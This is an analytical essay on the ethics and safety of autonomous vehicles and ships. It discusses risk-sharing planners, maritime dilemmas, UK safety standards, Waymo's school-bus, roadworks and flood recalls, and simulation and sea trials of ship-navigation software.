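Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, that driver doesn't know about the manoeuvre the car has planned. Their planner therefore makes two risk estimates for each encounter. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses that person's likely uncertainty about the car. An egoistic setting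 minimises the first estimate, an altruistic setting minimises the second, and a collective setting minimises their average.

They ran 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the average risk to other road users by 8.4–22.3%. The average distance the car covered changed by less than 2% in every comparison. The altruistic setting performed worst overall because it put the car at much more risk without consistently helping others more than the collective setting did.

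An 8% increase seems reasonable in exchange for this reduction, especially if the passenger's risk is tiny to begin with. But these figures are the planner's own estimates rather than counts of crashes, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Because the reduction is an average, some people's risk may have gone up. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. In one merge, the car took a narrow gap when they set it low and waited for a larger gap when they set it higher. A real car that overestimated how well others could see it might take the narrow gap and surprise them.

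### Collision, grounding and delay

Mariners also disagree about how to divide harm. In *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues*, the maritime researcher L. He sent 31 people, mostly ships' officers, a questionnaire about extreme situations, such as when a small boat blocks a narrow channel and a large ship may have to hit it or run aground.

Almost all the second and third mates preferred to run aground. A tanker captain would ram the boat, because a fully loaded supertanker can carry 300,000 tons of oil and might spill it if it grounded. Captains of other cargo ships were divided, and a lawyer was concerned that the crew not appear to have caused a collision deliberately or recklessly. There were too few answers to estimate how common each opinion is, but an engineer would have programmed the ship very differently after asking the tanker captain than after asking the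 mates.

The two pilots in the survey tried to avoid choosing between a collision and a grounding. They would slow the ship, drop anchor if necessary, and send tugs to drive the boat away. The paper therefore recommends having human pilots guide autonomous ships over longer distances near ports, which seems more useful than programming a preference for either outcome.

A more ordinary conflict is between keeping to a schedule and leaving other vessels enough room. The same article quotes guidance to pass at least two nautical miles from other ships on the high seas and one in restricted waters. Suppose a ship at 12 knots has a stationary fishing boat directly ahead. If the ship leaves its track ten miles before the boat and rejoins it ten miles after, passing two miles away instead of one adds 0.3 miles, or about a minute and a half. If it leaves only four miles before and rejoins four miles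 after, the extra mile of clearance adds three and a half minutes.

Software that notices the boat early can therefore give it a wide berth with little delay. But 20 such encounters a day would delay the ship by half an hour even with early turns, and it might miss its slot in port. The shipping company has a reason to let the ship pass closer, and the fishing crew would bear most of the risk.

### Rescue without a crew

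Rescue at sea is a harder case. International treaties require a ship's master to help people in distress if the master can do so without serious danger to the ship or those aboard. Under the main safety treaty, a master who could help but decides not to must record the reason in the ship's log. A crewless ship might receive a distress call from a sinking yacht while its master is in an office ashore.

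The master has fewer reasons to keep the ship away when it has no crew to endanger, but she can also offer less help. The ship could relay the call, light the area, shelter the yacht from the wind and perhaps release a life raft. It could not lift an unconscious swimmer from the water without special equipment, and moving a large hull among swimmers could kill them. The best model in the harbour tests chose acceptably in only half of the scenes with a person in the water.

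A crewless ship carrying a raft and a working radio could save someone far from land, though a shipowner might argue that sending one to help is pointless. Rules could require these ships to carry rescue equipment, which would reduce the savings from removing the crew.

The larger effect would come from having fewer crewed ships nearby. Suppose crewed ships pass a remote spot at random, one every three hours on average. If half of them are replaced by uncrewed ships, the average wait for a crewed ship doubles to six hours, which could be fatal in cold water. People in distress would be less safe even if the autonomous ships never collided with anything. Whether the savings justify that is a value judgment that can't be settled with collision statistics.

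### Listing the conflicts in advance

Rakow and colleagues propose that designers look for such conflicts before a vehicle enters service, an approach they call conflict-sensitive design. A conflict occurs when a system, given its beliefs, has no option that clearly serves its goals better than the others. Those beliefs may be wrong, as when two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road each expect the other not to yield, although both would.

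The main example is a car that passes cyclists legally but close enough to intimidate them. Designers begin with cautious guesses about what cyclists value, then build a simple model of the car's and the cyclist's goals, beliefs and possible actions. They search the model for situations where the goals clash, show these to cyclists as simulations, and revise both the model and their guesses about values. They repeat this until cyclists think the result reflects their expectations. Changing the light or the road surface in the simulation may reveal that spray from a wet road bothers cyclists, which a rule about distance alone would not cover.

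Designers can then remove the conflict by improving how the car interprets its surroundings, restricting what it does, or changing its goals. For example, they can train it to recognise a cyclist's discomfort, disable close passes, or allow a later arrival.

The researchers also extend the operational design domain to values. A value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) specifies which goals the system may trade against one another, under what conditions, and when it must hand the decision to someone else. In their example, a car on a highway may choose for itself between reducing emissions, saving time and helping traffic flow. These conditions apply:

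- The car may start making these choices only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds.
- The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.
- If the car is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

The gap between 60 and 30 seconds would stop the car from repeatedly switching in and out of this mode near an exit. The lower confidence threshold for leaving the highway also makes sense, since a late handover is more dangerous than a late arrival. But with the 85% threshold, the car could calculate an 80% chance that a one-hour trip will take more than 72 minutes and still not prompt the driver.

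The driver gets a limit on delay, but people who breathe the emissions or sit in the traffic get no such limit. Designers could add one, but the method doesn't require it. The method also needs someone who can take over, which is realistic for a choice about arrival time but much less so for a close pass that lasts two seconds. Rakow and colleagues describe a design and have not tested it on a vehicle. They also don't say how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned.

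In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), the same researchers use the example of a dog running into the road. The car can hit the dog, swerve towards an oncoming car or steer into a barrier. They assume that swerving risks only material damage, which seems optimistic. If it could kill a passenger, the car should hit the dog under the German commission's rules, which put human life above animal life. Listing conflicts in advance is useful here mainly because it gives someone time to check the assumption.

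### Where the law draws the line

Laws and official guidelines also have to specify how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this standard is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

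Beating careful drivers is a stricter standard than beating the average driver. If drunk, tired and distracted people drove 10% of all miles and had 40% of all crashes, the remaining drivers would have 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, a crash rate two-thirds of the average. Software that crashed 20% less often than average would still crash more often than these careful drivers.

In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government consulted on how to apply the standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that don't get tired. The government proposed to keep it because a higher standard had no agreed definition and could delay cars that would prevent crashes. The consultation covered ten draft principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It closed in September 2026, and BIBA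 (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft principles set standards for behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of setting a crash rate. An examiner can assess behaviour before a car has driven millions of miles. But the government assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and software that passes the examiner's tests could still make errors no human driver would.

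"Careful and competent driver" can also mean different things in different countries. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering its own test for automated lane-keeping, defines it as a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Many ordinary careful drivers would probably not meet that standard.

| Standard | What it requires | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
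| British law | at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers | in the 2024 Act, with detailed principles still in draft in June 2026 | how careful such a driver is |
| United Nations regulation on automated driving | at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver | not yet adopted in June 2026, when Britain expected it to take effect in early 2027 | how careful such a driver is |
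| German ethics commission | human life before animal life, and no distinctions by age or other personal features | official guidelines from 2017 | whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many |
| Equivalence to conventional ships | at least the safety of a crewed ship | a minimum proposed by He | which ships and which dangers to compare |

Unlike the others, the German rules restrict how a car may choose between people and set no limit on how often it may crash. The two kinds of standard are complementary, because a car could follow the German rules and still crash often, or meet the British standard while braking more readily for children than for the elderly.

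Whether a crewless ship is as safe as a conventional one depends on what people compare. It might have fewer collisions but be unable to pull anyone from the water. To call it equally safe, people would have to decide how many avoided collisions make up for a failed rescue.

### Acceptable to whom?

The main objection to this view is that "acceptable" may mean acceptable to people who don't bear the risk. A company, its customers and a regulator could all be content with a robotaxi that frightens cyclists. Van Lier and colleagues address this by following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes whether people accept a technology from whether its risks are ethically acceptable. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Whether its risks are justified also depends on who bears them, who has the power to accept them, and who can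 get protection or compensation.

That is a good answer in principle, but the procedure they propose is weaker. A group of experts decides whether a system suits a setting. The group should include "other stakeholders", but no member has a veto, so a cyclist on the panel could easily be outvoted.

Defenders can also reply that human drivers already impose risks on people who never agreed to them. If robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians, keeping robotaxis off the road would leave pedestrians in more danger, also without their consent. This reply is persuasive for any group that becomes safer, but not for a group that becomes less safe so that others can benefit, and a lower average injury rate doesn't rule out such a group.

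A regulator could require that no group face more risk than it does from human drivers. This seems fair, but it would be hard to verify for small groups. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians. If 1% of those crashes, or about one, involved wheelchair users, Waymo's cars would need to drive roughly 875 million miles without injuring any wheelchair users to show with 95% confidence that they were no more dangerous to this group than human drivers. Until then, regulators would have to rely on targeted tests and complaints.

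Complaints are useful only if engineers can work out what went wrong. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who reports that a car intimidated her. If the car recorded only its speed and its distance from her, the engineers might conclude that it had left enough room and never find out that it had soaked her with puddle water.

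## Whether repairs to robotaxis last

Once engineers know why a robotaxi frightened a cyclist, they can change the software in every car within days, whereas a complaint about a human driver improves one driver at most. If such repairs last, a fleet should steadily get closer to driving the way people want, even if it starts with many faults. Waymo's record since 2025 is the best available test of whether they last, because regulators have published much of what the company told them about three kinds of wrong choice: passing stopped school buses, entering roadworks and driving into floodwater.

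### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October and thought earlier incidents were likely, given how many miles Waymo's cars drive.

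Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district had counted 19 by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week during the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). In one of the Austin cases, a student was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused, the district told Reuters, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces.

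In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software release from August 2025. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the new predictions sometimes implied that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for. The car then drove on to clear the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It filed the recall on 10 December, when every car already had the new software.

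This failure had two of the four possible causes, a wrong prediction and a wrong priority. If the software had correctly predicted that the bus was not waiting for the car to move, the car would have stayed where it was. But if the car had been in the way, the old software would still have driven it past the stop arm, which few parents would want. Waymo was right to change the priority, because that should protect children even when the prediction is wrong again.

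The August release cannot have caused every incident, because one in Atlanta happened in May, and most cars did not receive the release until mid-September. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, although schools in the two cities had reported 25 violations by 20 November. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations.

### After the school-bus fix

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo sent the district a reassuring letter on 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo was still installing the fix, and the cars involved may have had the old software, so these violations don't prove that the fix failed.

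Later violations can't be explained that way. The district reported another on 1 December, and its total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That was five more in eight weeks, perhaps five of them school weeks. At the old rate, five school weeks would produce seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The January count is therefore weak evidence that the fix helped.

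One of these violations involved human error. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to the car's prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

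None of the four causes describes this case well, because the car stopped correctly and then received false information from a remote assistant. The November change to the car's priorities could not have prevented that. But Waymo's designers had decided that one answer from a remote assistant was enough to send the car past a bus, and they could have required a second check. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause.

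Austin's school district had also tried to help Waymo find the problem by lending it seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars, according to an account in the records of the Oregon Legislature. The official who arranged the tests said that "another two or three violations" followed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Violations could still have become less frequent, since the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. By Waymo's account, the fault had affected its cars for only about two months before the fix, which has since been in use for a year. If there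 were 12 violations in eight weeks before the fix and 20 in 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 62%.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That gap is better evidence than the January count. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came within about seven weeks, and at that rate the roughly 20 school weeks since March would have produced more than 30. Austin's public dashboard also listed only two school-bus incidents in 2026 by mid-May, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

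But a citation is issued only if a witness or camera catches the violation and someone follows up. The first case that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to a citation. Waymo's reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after every car had the fix. Waymo's cars probably pass school buses much less often now, but the recall alone does not seem to have been enough.

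### Driving into roadworks

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of its software directors, said the company had studied hazards including construction and police activity and made sure its software could "handle them all" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it made changes to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. A passenger whose Waymo drove through roadworks that month said that it sped up despite construction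 signs and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 systems in June. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a work zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September.

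On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the same day Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market, though it continued testing with people at the wheel. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations.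 By 18 November it had not said how long its review would take.

The Phoenix cases look like failures of perception, since Waymo said the cars did not recognise the roadworks. Waymo said the seven cars in May had failed to recognise the roadworks "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so the cause may have differed between cars. Too much priority on other hazards would be a failure of alignment, for example if a car recognised the closure but drove among the workers to get away from a slow truck. Neither Waymo nor California has published a cause for the closure incident in November.

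The public record also doesn't show whether the June software helped. Counting cars is misleading because seven cars with the same software can make the same mistake at one closure. Waymo's cars entered roadworks on at least three days in the 27 weeks before the May restriction, and on one known day in the 20 weeks after freeway driving resumed. The earlier rate would predict about two such days in 20 weeks, but one or none would still occur by chance about a third of the time. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which fairly describes their frequency. California still had good reason to act, since the same kind of error had returned after a repair and the people at risk were working on foot.

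The traffic break suggests that one part of the repair was too narrow. Waymo said the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". California's account does not mention roadworks there. If there were none, the improvement would not have applied, even though drivers should stay behind police who are holding back traffic, with or without roadworks.

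### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled 3,791 automated driving systems. NHTSA did not accept these restrictions as a final remedy and asked for an amended report, according to its *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

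The restrictions did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater for long. Within about a month, videos showed two of them stopped in a flood in Atlanta. Waymo suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, including Dallas, Houston and Austin, according to the Dallas Observer. It had thought it could fix the software without stopping the service. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May. By November it was carrying passengers in Dallas again.

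The San Antonio car detected the water but slowed down when it should have stopped. The planner may have been at fault, or the software may have underestimated the water's depth. As with braking for a possible pedestrian, the designers also had to decide how likely deep water must be before the car stops. Waymo has not published that threshold or the depth the car estimated, so outsiders can't tell whether the depth estimate was wrong or the designers set the threshold badly.

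Keeping cars away from floods is sensible while engineers work on the software, but it doesn't change how the cars respond to water, so one that reaches an unexpected flood could make the same choice again. This may have happened in Atlanta, although the recall concerned faster roads and the published accounts don't give the speed limits there.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The collision happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for these conditions, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the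 collision. The inquiry was still open in November, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

According to Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car had demonstrated a safety benefit by slowing before the impact. Braking presumably made the injuries less serious. But the car could not have braked for the child until its sensors could detect her, so the important question is how fast it should have been going before then. If it was going too fast, either its perception was at fault because it failed to recognise a school street at drop-off time, or its priorities were, because it recognised the street but gave too little weight to children it couldn't see. Waymo's reply to NHTSA might show which, but the published copy leaves the answers blank, including the number of times its cars had crossed school zones.

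The collision also weakens one of Waymo's arguments about school buses. In the December recall, Waymo accepted that passing a stopped bus could increase the risk of a collision, but pointed out that the car's sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully. Sensors are little help when a large vehicle hides a child. Drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child can step out too late for anyone to react.

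### Fixing the case or following the purpose

Waymo's supporters can explain these failures as rare cases that engineers are fixing one by one. No company could test every unusual driving situation in advance, but each repair reaches the whole fleet. The decline in school-bus citations fits this explanation. So does an earlier NHTSA investigation, which opened in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations and closed after Waymo updated its software.

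A less optimistic explanation is that the software learns to handle the listed case without following the rule's purpose. It would then fail again whenever the same purpose called for a different action, as it may have done at the traffic break. New problems keep appearing. CBS News mentions robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power outage and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks. In Dallas, a video appeared to show a Waymo running a red light that the company said was "heavily dimmed".

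These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a growing fleet will meet more unusual situations even if its software improves. A repaired behaviour can also fail again for reasons that have little to do with whether the software understands a rule's purpose. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed its predictions, and the next release could break something else. A repair lasts only if the company retests the old cases before every release. Human drivers know why they must stop for a school bus, but five apparently drove past the one in Austin.

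Better data could show which explanation is closer to the truth. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what part remote assistance played. With those answers, the agency could calculate violations per encounter before and after each update. Publicly, Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week.

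Suppose that means 3,000 encounters a week with stopped buses. The 12 citations in seven weeks would then be one for every 1,750 encounters. A new version that was no better would commit about 1.7 such violations a week and have only about a 3% chance of going two weeks without any. Waymo could therefore find out within weeks whether a repair had worked, provided it also detected violations that nobody cited.

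A lower rate for the repaired case would fit both explanations. To distinguish them, NHTSA would also need rates for related situations that the repair did not specifically cover. The numbers in the table are invented and show wrong choices per 10,000 encounters.

| Situation | Before the repair | After, if the repair follows the rule's purpose | After, if it covers only the listed case |
|---|---|---|---|
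| Stopped bus that the car seems to be blocking | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped bus with its stop arm out but broken lights | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Crossing guard holding up a stop sign | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Some of these situations are too rare to measure on the road, so regulators would have to stage them. Austin's parking-lot tests were a reasonable start, but Waymo knew they would involve school buses. A better test would use situations Waymo had not seen in advance, such as a crossing guard half hidden by a van or police holding back traffic where there are no roadworks. Regulators would need new situations each time, because Waymo would presumably fix how its cars handle any they failed.

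## What simulations and trials show about autonomous ships

Regulators who stage unfamiliar situations for a robotaxi can compare the results with a long driving record. Most of the evidence on autonomous ships comes from staged situations, many of them in simulators. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) explains that ships, unlike cars, are difficult to test with full-scale prototypes.

Simulators can help researchers find out whether officers on nearby ships would expect a manoeuvre, which collision counts don't show. A wrong guess about what another ship will do can be fatal, as in a 1972 collision in the English Channel that Porathe recounts in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*. The ferry St. Germain, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, turned slowly to port to find a clearer place to cross the shipping lanes. The pilot of the bulk carrier Adarte assumed the ferry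 would cross ahead of him, so he made a series of small turns to starboard to give way. The ferry kept turning, the ships collided, and the ferry sank, killing a number of passengers.

### Three minutes' warning or eighteen

*COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a Swedish study for the maritime research body Lighthouse, tested how much a ship's manoeuvres depend on its software settings. The researchers mostly used a program from the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to officers. They set it to carry out its own suggestions, although it was still in development and not yet meant to run that way.

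Two settings determined when the program acted. One was the time to the closest point of approach, the minutes until two ships would be nearest each other if neither changed course or speed. The other was the safety domain, a roughly oval area around the ship that other vessels should stay out of.

In a crossing near the Danish island of Anholt, the researchers set the time for starting a manoeuvre to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. A later start would require a sharper turn, but the program also suggested different kinds of manoeuvre at different settings. A navigation mark that the program treated as dangerous probably influenced the results. Still, an officer who had seen one such ship give way could not assume that the next would do so in the same way.

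Human officers also vary widely in when they act and how far apart they pass. Weber and colleagues cite 13 days of tracking data from Norwegian waters, in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 1.2 km apart. Under the formula that Müller and colleagues used to train their policy, an encounter began only in the last seven minutes, which is late by this standard.

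On open water, all ships that met head-on passed each other safely and in line with the COLREGs. Crossings were less predictable. When a container ship and a tanker had safety domains of the same size, the container ship gave way as it should. When the researchers doubled only the tanker's domain, the tanker also changed course, although as the stand-on vessel it should have held its course at first.

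The overtaking runs went worse. The ship being overtaken never kept its course and speed, and with the default settings it turned to starboard, towards the overtaking ship. This may have been because the domain is narrower on the port side, so the program could restore its clearance by getting the other ship to port.

### Half a mile ahead

One crossing shows how two ships can surprise each other without either starting out in breach of the rules. A container ship at 20 knots was going to cross half a nautical mile ahead of a tanker at 14.5 knots. The tanker was on its starboard side, so the container ship had to give way if there was a risk of collision. Both programs looked 12 minutes ahead, but they had these safety domains, in nautical miles:

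| Clearance required | Container ship | Tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| To starboard | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Astern | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| To port | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Suppose the courses crossed at right angles and the container ship passed 0.5 miles in front of the tanker. The container ship required only 0.27 miles of clearance to starboard, where the tanker would be, so by its settings there was no danger and nothing to give way to. The tanker required 1.0 mile of clearance ahead, so by its settings the container ship was coming too close and ought to keep clear.

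The COLREGs do not give a distance that would settle this. An officer might accept either pass, depending on the weather, the traffic and the ships, so each program's pass could count as a correct application of the crossing rule.

In the simulation, the container ship's program at first did not classify the tanker as dangerous, then switched back and forth. As the ships got closer, it turned to starboard. The new path infringed the tanker's domain, and the tanker also turned noticeably to starboard. That left the container ship room to turn back to port, keeping the tanker just outside its own small domain. (On the figures above, the original pass was already too close for the tanker, but Weber and colleagues report that it turned only after the container ship did.)

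By then a court could criticise the container ship for acting late and reversing its turn, and the tanker for not holding its course. But the trouble began when one ship calculated that there was a risk of collision and the other did not, and each ship's response then changed the other's calculation.

Giving every autonomous ship the same settings would remove this disagreement, but it would not have prevented the overtaking problem, which occurred with nearly identical default domains. It also would not help with crewed ships, whose officers have no such settings.

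### Three ships, with and without officers

The researchers then ran three-ship encounters that people had handled in an earlier simulator project. They added a second program, SHIPMAN, which starts to give way in a crossing when the other ship is within 30 ship lengths. If that means the ship's own length, the distance for the 169-metre container ship is 2.7 nautical miles. At the speeds and angle of the earlier example, SHIPMAN would act less than seven minutes before the ships met, while Wärtsilä's program would act 12 minutes before. An officer used to one program could wait five minutes too long for the other to turn.

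The human crews left orderly tracks. Some combinations of software did too, including a mix of both programs with Wärtsilä's default settings, but others left erratic ones. Weber and colleagues compared the tracks by eye and did not score the differences. The study is therefore good evidence that behaviour depends heavily on the settings, but it does not measure how often software would confuse other crews. The simulations also had calm water, good visibility and almost perfect sensor data, and real conditions would probably make the behaviour less regular.

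Some of the erratic behaviour came from the program replacing its route after each manoeuvre. In one encounter, a ship's new route avoided all the other ships, so its program no longer detected a crossing. The other ship's program did detect one and planned a path behind the first ship, but the first ship then turned at its next waypoint. Both ships turned at about the same time, and each turn triggered more calculations. Participants in the earlier project could use the Wärtsilä program as an adviser and adapt its suggestions to what the other ships did.

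Shallow water caused a different problem when two ships met head-on and the COLREGs required one to turn to starboard, towards shallows. With some settings that ship broke the rule and turned to port, while with others it turned to starboard. When the researchers added a stationary fishing boat to the starboard case, the ship passed 260 metres from the shallows, in an area where a chart could be wrong by more than 500 metres. Good seamanship suggests that the other ship should instead notice the lack of room and turn early.

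These results are from 2023, and some of the faults look fixable. In one crossing, the program turned a stand-on vessel to port while labelling that turn as contrary to the COLREGs. A newer version may no longer do this, but someone would still have to choose the safe distance.

### From the simulator to a 17-ton boat

Software that steers well in simulation may fail on a real vessel, which drifts with the current and responds late to commands. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a 17-ton boat without further training. The boat kept to 10 knots, and the policy chose among 18 headings once a second.

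During training, the researchers varied the current at random and added small errors to sensor readings and commands so the policy could not depend on one exact set of conditions. They also gave it a short history of observations so it could infer how the boat was moving. A separate check blocked any heading that would lead to a collision within a short time, such as five steps.

At sea, the full policy steered smoothly and without collisions. A version trained without the random variation weaved, and one without the history steered erratically and collided. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only in the software, but the boat also had to avoid real vessels detected through AIS. An operator in the cabin could take over at any time. Cui and colleagues do not report how many runs they made at sea.

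In simulation, the policy reached its destination in 93% of coastal runs and 90% of port runs, compared with 83% and 77% for a policy rewarded for obeying the COLREGs. These percentages are consistent with 30 runs per policy in each setting, with 28 successes against 25 on the coast and 27 against 23 in port. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

To succeed, the boat also only had to arrive in time without a collision. The policy's reward did not include giving way to the right ship, and the simulated vessels followed their routes whatever it did. The check covers five one-second steps, or about 26 metres at 10 knots, so it prevents last-moment collisions but does not make the boat turn early enough for another crew to notice. The trials are encouraging evidence that a policy can learn in simulation to handle a real boat, but weak evidence that mariners would understand its turns.

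### Ships in service

Most recent ventures in AI navigation only assist the bridge team, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. A few ships in commercial service go further. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory to a port. Porathe reported that the plan in 2019 was for it to sail autonomously by 2022. According to Yara, whose cargo it carries, the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023 under human supervision, and kept a crew of three aboard because of regulatory issues.

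Its operator has since moved some of the supervision ashore. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that one vessel was approved for shore-based operation in July 2025 and that a trial with three vessels per operator began in February 2026. Bridge teams were still aboard during that trial.

The route is short but can be busy. Gas carriers and ships with hazardous cargo use the area, along with pleasure boats and kayaks in summer. In 2015 the local traffic service asked ships to alter their planned routes 623 times.

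Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has four ships in commercial use. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives their routes and the dates they passed government inspection.

| Ship | Type | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
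| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | vehicle and cargo ship | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| Mikage | container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The programme calls all four ships "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars, where it describes what a system is designed to do. A photograph in The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member monitoring the screens on Genbu's bridge. Two centres ashore also support the ships.

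Traffic in the demonstrations was not always demanding. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the ferry sailed through calm water, detected a ship ahead and changed its route. JST adds that the operator will make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew know them better. *Hokuren Maru No. 2* should provide a harder test because parts of its route have thick fog and many fishing boats. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes the programme as the first to navigate congested waters autonomously, but does not report how many other ships were encountered or how close they came.

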